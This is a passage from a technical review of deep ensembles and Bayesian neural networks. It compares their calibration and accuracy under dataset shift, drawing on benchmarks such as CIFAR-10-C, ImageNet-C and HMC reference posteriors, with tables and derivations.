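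By contrast, an ensemble's correction varies with how much its members disagree, and disagreement tends to rise with corruption. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement on CIFAR-10 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when members give identical probabilities. It rose from 0.037 on clean images to 0.176 at the highest corruption severity. The ensemble's correction therefore grew without any labelled shifted data, but not enough to restore calibration.

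Researchers have also tried to make temperature scaling adapt to shift. Roschewitz and colleagues describe one method that fits the temperature on randomly altered validation images, which works only to the extent that the alterations resemble the later shift. Another sets a separate temperature for each input based on its distance from known examples in the network's internal representation. The calibration method in *TrustMix* (2026), fitted only on clean data, had the lowest ECE or was statistically tied for it at the highest severity on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, though other calibrators sometimes had a better NLL. So a correction fitted on clean data need not fail as badly as a single temperature does.

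### Digits, newsgroups and advertisements

Ovadia and colleagues rotated MNIST digits or moved them sideways by increasing amounts. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set, but under large shifts it had a much better Brier score than every other method, including the ensemble. It was less confident in general, and its confident predictions were right more often than those of the other methods.

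Variational inference was less successful on larger problems. To make it work on CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues had to apply it to only one layer in each block of the network and remove batch normalisation, a standard aid to training. Even then, its median Brier score was worse than those of dropout and the ensemble. They had difficulty getting it to work on ImageNet, and it failed outright on advertising data. They concluded that the ranking of methods on MNIST is a poor guide to their ranking on other datasets.

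The text experiment is weaker evidence about dataset shift than its description suggests. Ovadia and colleagues trained a recurrent network on ten of the twenty topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and used posts from the other ten as "shifted" data, so all of the shifted posts belonged to unknown classes. The ensemble was the only method whose entropy was consistently higher on these posts than on posts from the known topics. Higher entropy on unknown classes is useful for deciding when to abstain, but the comparison does not test calibration.

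The advertising experiment has graded shift. It uses the Criteo dataset, which has 37 million examples, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and the task is to predict whether a user clicks on an ad. Ovadia and colleagues replaced each categorical value with a random one with a set probability, which they raised in steps. This roughly imitates categories appearing and disappearing over time.

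| | Brier, median | Brier, 75th | ECE, median | ECE, 75th | NLL, 75th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.385 | 0.409 | 9.7% | 13.5% | 0.986 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.391 | 0.416 | 11.3% | 14.9% | 1.047 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.373 | 0.393 | 8.5% | 11.6% | 0.624 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.366 | 0.395 | 10.0% | 14.1% | 0.608 |

The ensemble had the best Brier score under moderate scrambling, but dropout overtook it once the probability of replacement passed 60%. The ensemble's ECE was slightly worse than a single network's, but its NLL was much better, which suggests that it made fewer very confident mistakes.

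Being the best method here may not mean much, because predicting the average click rate for every ad would have done better under such heavy scrambling. About a quarter of the examples are clicks, and a constant forecast of 25% would have a Brier score of about 0.375 and an NLL of about 0.562. Every method in the table does worse than that at the 75th percentile.

Temperature scaling made all of these scores worse. The single network's NLL of 0.986 is higher than the 0.693 it would get by giving every ad a 50% chance. A temperature above 1 moves forecasts towards 50% and would have reduced the loss, so the fitted temperature was almost certainly below 1, which means the network had been underconfident on clean data. Scaling then made its forecasts more confident on shifted data, where they were less accurate.

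### How many members, and how large a network

Ovadia and colleagues also varied ensemble size while increasing Gaussian blur. On CIFAR-10, adding members continued to improve results up to an ensemble of 50, but about five members gave most of the gain.

For the Brier score, one can derive this from the variance identity. Let $\mu$ be the average prediction over all possible random seeds, and $V$ the variance of one member's prediction around $\mu$, summed over the classes. If the members' seeds are independent, the expected score of an ensemble of $M$ members is

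$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{BS}(\bar p, y)] = \mathrm{BS}(\mu, y) + \frac{V}{M}.$$

Going from one member to $M$ therefore gives $1 - 1/M$ of the gain from an infinite ensemble, which is 80% for five members, 90% for ten and 98% for fifty. Dataset shift can change $V$, and therefore the total possible gain, but not these fractions. With $V = 0.046$, the formula reproduces the ImageNet scores of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues for two, five and ten members to within 0.001. No such formula exists for ECE, so a sixth member could change calibration by more or less than we would expect from the Brier score.

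To check whether the ensemble's advantage came from having more weights, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single network and the dropout network on CIFAR-10. Under medium and heavy corruption, the wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated than the originals.

This control was limited. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, because each layer then has twice as many inputs and outputs, so the wider network was still less than half the size of the ensemble. The control also covered only one dataset and one change of width, and later experiments found larger single networks that match ensembles.

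### Replications and newer networks

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019) published an early independent comparison, *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*. They trained networks on computer-generated street scenes to label each pixel with a class such as road or car, then tested them on photographs of real streets. The shift was large but had no graded levels. As the ensemble grew to as many as 16 members, its ECE fell sharply and then levelled off. By that point it had gone from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Monte Carlo dropout improved less and stayed somewhat overconfident. On a second task, distance estimation, the ensemble's calibration improved with more members, while dropout's got worse with more samples. Gustafsson and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.5 and acknowledged that careful tuning might close the gap on individual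 tasks.

Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) released code and results for 19 methods in *Uncertainty Baselines*. Google Research's *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* presents the collection as a successor to the 2019 benchmark. The 2021 paper adds little independent confirmation of the earlier results, because five of its authors also worked on the 2019 study and its plot of ImageNet-C results omits the methods' names to discourage readers from ranking them.

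Zamyatin and colleagues, a separate group, replicated the work more closely. They followed the 2019 protocol with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and repeated each experiment with five seeds. The first three columns below are for the highest corruption severity.

| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | ECE on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 55.8% | 2.545 | 32.3% | 3.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 57.8% | 2.054 | 25.1% | 2.1% |
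| Ensemble | 57.5% | 1.682 | 20.6% | 0.7% |

The ranking on NLL and ECE matches the original study, but the ensemble was no more accurate than dropout. Its calibration was also poor in absolute terms under severe corruption, where its confidence was off by about 21 percentage points, compared with less than one point on clean images. A hospital that checked calibration only on clean scans would have missed this.

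All of these classifiers are convolutional networks, but many current ones are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) tests an ensemble of three transformers that were pretrained and fine-tuned separately. The ensemble was 1.5 points more accurate than a single network on clean ImageNet images. On ImageNet-C, the gap was 2.7 points at severity 1 and 4.0 points at severity 5 (36.0% against 32.0%). The Brier score at severity 5 was 0.76 for the ensemble, 0.79 for dropout and 0.80 for the single network. The ensemble's advantage grew with severity, but it was small compared with the drop in accuracy caused by the corruption.

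*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (Şuteu and Şerban, 2026) reports calibration for the same type of transformer, with four members per ensemble. The table gives the ECE averaged over 15 types of corruption.

| | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, single network | 4.2% | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| ImageNet-C, ensemble | 1.5% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
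| CIFAR-100-C, single network | 8.2% | 13.6% | 23.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C, ensemble | 5.4% | 9.0% | 17.1% |

On ImageNet-C the ensemble stayed almost perfectly calibrated while its accuracy fell from 76% to 44%, but on CIFAR-100-C its ECE more than tripled. Both tests used the same architecture and types of corruption, so a good result on one benchmark is weak evidence about the next. The members all started from one pretrained network, which may have made them more alike than fully independent members. Neither transformer study tested a temperature-scaled single network on corrupted images, so it is unclear how much of the ensemble's advantage a simple reduction in confidence would have matched.

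Some recent corruption tests are less favourable to ensembles. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) applied noise, blur, fog, brightness changes and JPEG compression to real street scenes. Ensembles labelled the pixels more accurately, but whether their calibration improved depended on the metric and on how the members' outputs were combined. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 pretrained models for satellite images under increasing amounts of artificial cloud, and ensembles improved calibration for only some of them at severity 3. The pretrained part of each model stayed frozen, so members built on the same model could differ only in the small classifier on top. If cloud distorts their shared features, averaging the members can do little to correct the distortion.

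## How independent training compares with Bayesian sampling

In most of the corruption benchmarks, deep ensembles did better than methods that draw samples around one trained network, such as Monte Carlo dropout. Training with different random seeds leads to different local optima of the training loss, often called modes. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) hypothesized that ensembles do better because networks within one mode make similar predictions, so sampling there mostly repeats the same mistakes, while separate runs reach modes with different predictions.

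### How much separately trained networks differ

Fort and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and saved copies during training. Copies from the same run mostly predicted the same labels, while networks from different runs disagreed much more often. The weight vectors of different runs were also almost perpendicular. This is weaker evidence that the runs learned different functions, because two networks with very different weights can compute the same function, for example if their hidden units are in a different order.

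They then sampled networks from around a trained one in four ways. They moved the weights in random directions, applied dropout, and drew weights from two Gaussians fitted to the last steps of training. One Gaussian treated the weights as independent, and the other captured the main directions in which they had moved together. For each sampled network, they plotted accuracy $a$ against diversity, the fraction $d$ of images that it labels differently from the original. A less accurate network differs more from the original because it makes more mistakes, so they divided $d$ by the sampled network's error rate, $1-a$.

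This division does not remove the problem completely. Let $a^*$ be the original network's accuracy and $C$ the number of classes. Fort and colleagues derived two reference values for $d$, one for a network whose mistakes are unrelated to the original's and one for a copy of the original with some labels flipped at random:

$$d_{\text{unrelated}} = a^*(1-a) + a(1-a^*) + \frac{C-2}{C-1}(1-a^*)(1-a), \qquad d_{\text{flipped}} = \frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{Ca^*-1}.$$

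With ten classes and an original network of accuracy $a^* = 0.9$, flipping a copy's predicted labels until its accuracy falls to 0.8 gives a normalised diversity of 0.56, although the copy has learned nothing new. A network with 0.8 accuracy whose mistakes were unrelated to the original's would score 1.39. A high diversity score therefore means little without the corresponding accuracy.

Independently trained networks had a better combination of accuracy and diversity than any of the four kinds of sample. The gap was wider on harder datasets and with more powerful networks. The independent networks still had many mistakes in common, since they were less diverse than the formula predicts for networks with unrelated mistakes.

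Fort and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much five networks from each method disagreed on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Networks from independent runs disagreed most, and the gap between them and the other methods grew as the corruption became more severe. On SVHN, whose classes a CIFAR-10 model has not been trained on, the divergence was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.155 for random directions, 0.153 for copies from one run, 0.087 for the Gaussian with joint directions and 0.034 for the Gaussian with independent weights.

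The variance identity for the Brier score shows why this matters. Suppose an ensemble has $M$ runs with $S$ sampled networks from each. Let $V_b$ be the variance of predictions between runs, $V_w$ the variance within a run, and $\mu$ the average prediction over all runs and samples. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{BS}(\bar p, y)] = \mathrm{BS}(\mu, y) + \frac{V_b}{M} + \frac{V_w}{MS}.$$

Drawing more samples from one run shrinks only the last term. If $V_b = 0.08$ and $V_w = 0.02$, one run with unlimited samples still has an excess of 0.08 over $\mathrm{BS}(\mu, y)$. Five runs with one network each have an excess of 0.02, and unlimited sampling within those runs would reduce it to 0.016. This matches the experiments, in which sampling around every member improved an ensemble further but the number of runs mattered more. The comparison is not exact, because $\mu$ also depends on the sampling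 method. Fort and colleagues measured disagreement but did not vary it independently, so their results support the explanation but do not prove that disagreement caused the better scores.

They also separated the two things that a random seed determines, the initial weights and the order of the training data. Varying either one made the networks differ, but the initial weights had the larger effect. Data order mattered more at high learning rates, where each batch moves the weights further. Networks that start from the same weights may remain less diverse, even with a sampler designed to visit several modes. Cyclical stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo repeatedly raises the learning rate to push a network out of its current mode, yet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 its networks were less diverse than independently trained ones.

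### The Bayesian interpretation

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that deep ensembles are a form of Bayesian inference, whereas the first benchmarks treated them as an alternative to it. Wilson and Izmailov judge a method by how well it approximates the Bayesian integral over weights. A network from another mode improves the approximation a lot, while a second network from the same mode improves it little because its predictions are nearly the same. On this view, the members need not be samples from the posterior, as long as they cover its important regions.

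Wilson and Izmailov compared deep ensembles and variational inference on a one-dimensional regression problem small enough for a nearly exact Bayesian answer. As they added networks, the ensemble's predictions quickly approached that answer, while those of variational inference, which stayed in one mode, hardly changed and were far too certain in the gaps between clusters of data. They also proposed MultiSWAG, which fits a Gaussian around each ensemble member and draws 20 networks from each Gaussian. On heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images, it had a clearly better NLL than a deep ensemble with the same number of training runs, although prediction takes more compute.

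One objection to deep ensembles is that they ignore the width of each posterior mode. In *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, Hoffmann and Elster (2021) show that the usual ensemble formulas follow from replacing the posterior with equally weighted spikes at the trained weights. They call this a crude approximation and warn that it can seriously understate epistemic uncertainty in regression.

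There is also the earlier objection that independently trained members need not be posterior samples. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, add a force that pushes members apart. With $k$ a measure of similarity between two sets of weights and $\epsilon$ the step size, each member $i$ moves by

$$\epsilon\left(\nabla_{w_i} \log p(w_i \mid \mathcal{D}) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i, w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i, w_j)}\right).$$

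Training with the first term alone is ordinary ensemble training. Adding the second makes the members' distribution converge to the posterior as the number of members goes to infinity, a guarantee that is less useful for small ensembles. In D'Angelo and Fortuin's one-dimensional test, ordinary ensembles and ensembles with repulsion between weights both underestimated uncertainty between clusters. Only ensembles with repulsion between the members' predictions came close to the reference. Ordinary ensembles had done well in a similar test by Wilson and Izmailov, so toy problems do not establish how well independent training approximates the posterior.

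Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, prove that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging if the prior is learned from the data. Suppose the prior puts all its probability on weights that fit the training data equally well, so that $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta) = c$ for all of them. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\pi(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto c\,\pi(\theta) \propto \pi(\theta),$$

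so the posterior equals the prior. If every member maximises the likelihood, equally weighted spikes at the members are such a prior, and it is also one of the priors that make the training data most probable. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that one could call such priors too strong, because they make Bayesian inference trivial. They also note that work by Wild and colleagues from 2024, which fixes the prior in advance, found that ensembles are not Bayesian unless the members train jointly with a term that encourages diversity.

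The theorem does not explain why ensembles do well under shift, because a single network that maximises the likelihood also meets its conditions, with a prior that puts all its probability on one set of weights. Five identical copies of that network meet them too. The members of a real ensemble may not meet them, since weight decay and early stopping both keep a network from maximising the likelihood exactly.

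### Tests against near-exact inference

If ensembles did well because they approximate the posterior, a better approximation should do even better. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* HMC simulates a particle sliding over the posterior's surface and records its position, which is a set of network weights, at intervals. Given enough time, these weights are samples from the exact posterior. Izmailov and colleagues ran three such chains for a 20-layer residual network on 512 specialised processors and kept 240 samples from each. For CIFAR-10 this took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

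They compared HMC with an ensemble of 50 networks, variational inference and several samplers that need less computation. The simplest of these samplers, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), adds noise to ordinary training steps so that the weights keep moving through the posterior. The table gives each method's distance from HMC as total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities and ranges from 0 to 1. In HMC's own row, the distance is between one chain and the other two.

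| | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Distance from HMC, clean | Distance from HMC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 0.074 | 0.133 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.190 | 0.334 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 0.115 | 0.220 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 0.136 | 0.245 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 0.110 | 0.214 |
| SGLD with momentum | 89.4% | 78.2% | 0.109 | 0.203 |
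| The same, cyclical | 89.6% | 76.4% | 0.099 | 0.194 |
| The same, cyclical and preconditioned | 87.5% | 73.4% | 0.111 | 0.205 |

On clean images, HMC was more accurate than the ensemble and far more accurate than a single network. On corrupted images, its accuracy was 70.9%, no better than a single network's and six points below the ensemble's. A method that reproduced HMC's predictions perfectly would have the same accuracy, so predicting more like HMC does not necessarily make a method more robust to corruption. For example, the preconditioned sampler's predictions on corrupted images were closer to HMC's than the ensemble's were, but 3.6 points less accurate.

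SGLD was more accurate than the ensemble on both clean and corrupted images, so independent training is not always better than sampling. The paper's text describes the ensemble as closer to HMC than SGLD is on clean images, measured by total variation, but its table shows SGLD closer.

HMC was worse than the ensemble at classifying damaged images of known classes, but better at detecting images from unknown classes. When Izmailov and colleagues used low confidence to detect unknown classes, HMC was less confident on a random SVHN image than on a random CIFAR-10 image 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble. It was also very slightly better when the unknown images came from CIFAR-100.

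### Why a faithful posterior can fail under shift

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to directions in input space along which the training data do not vary. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and labels the same. In MNIST, for example, some pixels near the border are black, with value zero, in every training image. The first layer multiplies each of these pixels by a weight, but the product is always zero, so the weight doesn't affect how well the network fits the data. If the weight is independent of the others under the prior, its posterior is the same as its prior.

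When a border pixel is black in every training image, ordinary training with weight decay shrinks its weights to zero, because non-zero values add to the penalty without improving the fit. HMC instead draws them at random from the prior, as an exact Bayesian method should. The difference affects predictions only when noise or fog brightens the border. The brighter pixels then have no effect on the ordinary network, while each sampled network multiplies them by random weights and passes the result to later layers.

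Because the random weights have mean zero, their effects would cancel out when averaged over many samples if the model were linear in its weights. They don't cancel out in most networks, which apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU that replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a neuron receives zero from the rest of the image, the prior on each weight has standard deviation 1, and 100 border pixels brighten from 0 to 0.5. The neuron's input then has standard deviation $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5^2} = 5$ across samples. Since ReLU keeps only the positive inputs, the neuron's average output is about 2.0 instead of 0.

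The same argument applies to any linear relation that all training inputs satisfy, such as two pixels whose values always add up to the same number. In convolutional networks, the relation has to hold within the small patches that the first layer processes. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to MNIST images. The Bayesian network performed much worse when the noise was along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, but an ordinary network did not. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

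The mechanism also fits the pattern across corruptions. Bayesian networks did badly on noise, which breaks linear relations between pixels, but were competitive when the digits were rotated, scaled, sheared or moved, which tends to preserve those relations. The largest gap Izmailov and colleagues highlight is for coarsely pixelated CIFAR-10 images, where HMC had 44% accuracy and a single ordinary network had 69%.

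The best evidence for the mechanism comes from changing the prior. Izmailov and colleagues gave first-layer weights a small prior variance in directions where the training data barely vary, changing nothing else in the method. In two of their three main settings, this made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles on many shifts. But the Bayesian network still did worse than a single ordinary network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and the new prior alone helped little for a convolutional network on MNIST.

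A deep ensemble avoids the problem because weight decay shrinks each member's weights along the unused directions toward zero. Without that penalty, these weights would stay at their random starting values. The drawback is that if part of the image was always black in training, no member's prediction will change when something important appears there, so disagreement between members won't help detect it.

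### How reliable the reference is

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) used the same HMC samples to test newer methods on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG (the Gaussian approximation that MultiSWAG repeats for each member) and iVON, a newer form of variational inference, all came closer to HMC than a deep ensemble did, although each samples around one network. Ensembles of these methods came closer still. Covering several modes therefore does not by itself make deep ensembles the best approximation of HMC, although Wilson and Izmailov's argument might suggest that it does. Closeness to HMC also does not determine which method works best in practice. On real-world image shifts in the same study, deep ensembles were generally more accurate than methods that sample around one network.

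These comparisons assume that the HMC samples represent the posterior. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) question this in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*. If each of the three chains had explored the whole posterior, they should make nearly the same predictions. They agreed on 90% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images but on less than 60% of the images under some corruptions. Sets resampled from a single chain agreed on more than 94% of images throughout, so the disagreement was not due to having too few samples. HMC is therefore least reliable as a reference under shift, where the comparison matters most. In the table above, the chains differ from one another by 0.133 on corrupted images, while the distances of the ensemble and the four cheaper samplers from HMC all lie between 0.194 and 0.220, so small differences among those distances mean little.

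The argument about unused directions is a proof about the exact posterior, so its explanation of the failure does not depend on the chains. Sharma and colleagues also ran HMC on tables of numerical data, using networks small enough to sample more accurately. They sorted each dataset by one feature and held out the middle 10% for testing, so the networks had to predict within a gap in the training data. As they treated more of the weights as random, the predictions improved and then got worse.

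## Random seeds, hyperparameters and architectures as sources of diversity

Independently trained networks differ more than networks sampled around a single solution. But the members of a standard deep ensemble still share their architecture, training settings and data, and they make many of the same mistakes. Several groups have tried to make members differ more by varying the architecture, settings or data. Their results are hard to interpret, partly because a change that makes a network different can also change its accuracy, so a better ensemble may just have better members. Methods that choose members from a large pool also train many networks that they then discard, which makes them hard to compare with a standard ensemble of five, which needs only five training runs.

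### Hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are settings that one fixes before training, such as the dropout rate or the strength of weight decay. Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, proposed hyper-deep ensembles, which vary both the hyperparameters and the random seed. Building one with $K$ members takes four steps:

1. Train a large pool of networks with randomly chosen hyperparameters.
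2. Select an ensemble greedily. Starting from nothing, repeatedly add the network that most improves the ensemble's score on validation data. The same network can enter more than once, which gives it more weight in the average.
3. Retrain each selected setting from $K$ random seeds.
4. Run the greedy selection again on the retrained networks.

If the last step picks $K$ seeds of the same setting, the result is an ordinary deep ensemble, so the procedure produces a different kind of ensemble only when such an ensemble does better on the validation data.

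For their main tests, Wenzel and colleagues tried 100 settings of label smoothing (training on slightly softened labels) and of the weight decay in each part of the network. The seed-only ensemble used the best setting from the same search. These are the results for a 20-layer residual network on clean images, with four members per ensemble.

| | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 ECE |
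|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 68.2% | 1.178 | 6.4% | 92.7% | 0.262 | 3.5% |
| Seeds only | 72.6% | 0.971 | 5.9% | 93.7% | 0.193 | 1.0% |
| Hyper-deep | 74.2% | 0.925 | 4.9% | 94.0% | 0.192 | 1.2% |

On CIFAR-100, hyper-deep ensembles clearly outperform ensembles that vary only the random seed, but the gain on CIFAR-10 is tiny. The CIFAR-100 gain also shrank with a much larger network, where the hyper-deep ensemble had a negative log-likelihood of 0.652 and the seed-only ensemble had 0.661.

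On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, every ensemble did better than a single network, but the different kinds of ensemble had similar mean accuracies, possibly because both selection steps used clean validation images and so favoured differences between members that help on clean images.

The four-member ensemble requires up to 112 trained networks: 100 for the search and up to 16 for the retraining step, four of which the search has already produced. The seed-only ensemble requires 103 if one counts the search for its setting, so the two need similar amounts of training for anyone who would tune the hyperparameters anyway. Wenzel and colleagues used smaller networks to test whether the retraining was worthwhile. They compared a five-member hyper-deep ensemble, which took 70 networks, with a single greedy selection from 70 networks that all had different settings. With a small convolutional network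 on CIFAR-100, the accuracies were 46.6% and 45.9%, respectively. They considered such differences insubstantial and concluded that one can skip the retraining if the initial search is large enough.

### Architectures

Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, varied the architecture instead. Their method trains a pool of networks with different architectures (400 networks for CIFAR), then selects ensemble members from it greedily, using each network at most once. The simpler version draws architectures at random from a space of about $10^{18}$ designs. The other version evolves them, starting with 50 random architectures. It repeatedly picks a parent from among those that work well together as an ensemble, trains a slightly altered copy and discards the oldest network from the population.

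Unlike Wenzel and colleagues, they selected members on shifted validation data when they expected shifted test data. The training images were uncorrupted, the validation images had speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter or altered saturation, and the test images had 15 other corruptions. This tests whether choosing members for one shift helps with another, although some corruptions in the two sets are similar, such as Gaussian blur and defocus blur. The validation corruptions were also as severe as the test corruptions, and a hospital could match the severity only if it knew in advance how severe the shift would be.

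One experiment compares the sources of diversity directly, with ten members per ensemble. The table gives the error rates.

| What varies besides the seed | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, severity 5 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 43.3% | 28.8% | 68.4% |
| Learning rate and weight decay | 8.1% | 40.8% | 28.1% | 67.2% |
| Depth and width | 8.0% | 42.1% | 28.8% | 67.9% |
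| Architecture, random search | 8.0% | 38.1% | 28.4% | 61.3% |
| Architecture, evolution | 7.7% | 34.9% | 28.4% | 60.7% |

On clean images, it hardly matters whether an ensemble's members differ in random seed, hyperparameters or architecture. Under severe corruption, mixing architectures lowers the error rate by 5 to 8 percentage points compared with varying only the seed, while varying hyperparameters lowers it by at most 2.5 points.

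Part of this gap comes from the selection, because every ensemble except the first used shifted validation data. The main experiment helps separate the effect of selection from the effect of mixing architectures. On CIFAR-100 at severity 5, the error rate was 68.5% for ten copies of a standard architecture, 64.3% for ten copies of the architecture that did best on shifted validation data, and 62.4% for a mixture of architectures from random search. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from finding a more robust architecture and one third from mixing. On CIFAR-10, where the three error rates were 42.9%, 41.1% and 38.0%, mixing accounted for more than half.

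Zaidi and colleagues also compared the methods with equal amounts of search, on a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They trained one optimised architecture from many seeds and greedily selected ensemble members from the resulting networks. When each method trained 400 networks in total, mixed architectures had the better NLL, and the evolutionary version did so with only 200.

These comparisons did not hold member accuracy fixed, but better members do not explain the result. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the members of the mixed ensemble from random search had a mean NLL of 0.485, worse than the 0.438 for the seed-only ensemble, whose architecture came from the same kind of search. The mixed ensemble still had a lower error rate, at 9.4% against 10.8%. Stronger members do sometimes produce the better ensemble. In a space of 15,625 architectures, small enough to test every one, an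 ensemble of three copies of the best architecture had an error rate of 7.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images, while the mixed ensembles had at least 7.6%.

### Training methods and data

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, came closer to holding member accuracy fixed. They paired a standard 50-layer residual network, which was about 76% accurate on ImageNet, with other models that were between 74% and 78% accurate. They fitted a temperature for each model before averaging. They measured how far two models' errors overlap by counting the images that exactly one of them classified correctly.

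| Second model | Its accuracy | Exactly one model right | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, new seed | 76.2% | 8.5% | 77.3% |
| Different learning rate and weight decay | 75.7% | 10.1% | 77.5% |
| Different architecture (Inception-V3) | 77.4% | 12.7% | 79.5% |
| Different objective, same images (SimCLR) | 75.6% | 12.8% | 78.4% |
| Different objective and data (CLIP-S) | 75.7% | 16.9% | 80.4% |
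| Different objective and data (ALIGN) | 75.5% | 23.0% | 83.4% |

SimCLR first learns to match altered versions of the same image, while CLIP and ALIGN learn to match images with text.

Let $e$ be the share of images that exactly one model gets right, and $c$ the fraction of those that the average gets right. Ignoring the few images on which both models are wrong but their average is right, the pair's accuracy is

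$$\text{mean accuracy of the two models} + \left(c - \tfrac12\right)e .$$

Averaging therefore helps only if it gets more than half of these cases right. The figures in the table imply that $c$ is about 0.6 for a new seed and about 0.8 for ALIGN, so ALIGN gains from both a larger $e$ and a larger $c$. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that when models are trained in very different ways, each tends to be more confident on the images that only it gets right. They also found that CLIP-S did better on classes of man-made objects and the residual network did better on classes from nature.

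These results are for clean ImageNet images, so they do not show that the gains last under shift. The comparison also did not hold training compute fixed. CLIP and ALIGN were trained on much larger datasets, which may explain some of the gain. More data of a similar kind made less difference. A vision transformer also trained on a larger version of ImageNet had an error overlap similar to Inception-V3's.

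### Rewarding disagreement during training

Another approach is to reward disagreement in the loss function. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on 574 ensembles of image classifiers. They trained all the members together on

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ell(p_m, y) + \gamma D(p_1, \dots, p_M),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss of one member and $D$ measures how much the members disagree on a training example. A negative $\gamma$ rewards disagreement, a positive one penalises it, and zero gives an ordinary ensemble. (The paper's general formula has a minus sign before $\gamma$, which contradicts its own description.) They tried four versions of $D$, based on the variance of the members' probabilities, two forms of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the gap between the members' mean loss and the ensemble's loss.

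Rewarding disagreement raised the accuracy of 73% of the ensembles of small networks. It lowered the accuracy of 61% of the ensembles of large networks and made no significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three 18-layer residual networks had an accuracy of 71.5% with ordinary training, 71.1% at $\gamma = -0.5$ and 70.2% at $\gamma = -0.9$. Penalising disagreement maintained or improved the accuracy of 74% of the large-network ensembles, but it harmed more than half of the small-network ones. NLL, Brier score and ECE followed similar patterns, as did accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10.1 is a mild shift, so these objectives might help more under heavy corruption.

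Large networks lose accuracy because most of their predictions are already confident and correct. The members' probabilities for the true class lie between 0 and 1, so the mean of their squares is at most their mean $\bar p$. Their variance is therefore at most

$$\bar p - \bar p^2 = \bar p(1-\bar p).$$

If the members assign the true class a probability of 0.99 on average, the variance of those probabilities cannot exceed 0.0099. No member can go above 1 to offset another that drops to 0.6. To reach a variance of 0.09, the average must fall to 0.9 or lower, which raises the ensemble's NLL from 0.010 to at least 0.105. If two members both assign the true class 0.5, however, they can move to 0.2 and 0.8 without changing the average. Small networks make more uncertain predictions of this kind, so their predictions can differ more without raising the ensemble's NLL.

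This matters because the reward increased disagreement mostly on images that an ordinary ensemble classified correctly. Two other results fit the explanation. Large networks trained for regression, where an overestimate can cancel an underestimate, benefited from the reward. Classifiers trained with label smoothing, which discourages very confident predictions, were harmed less by it.

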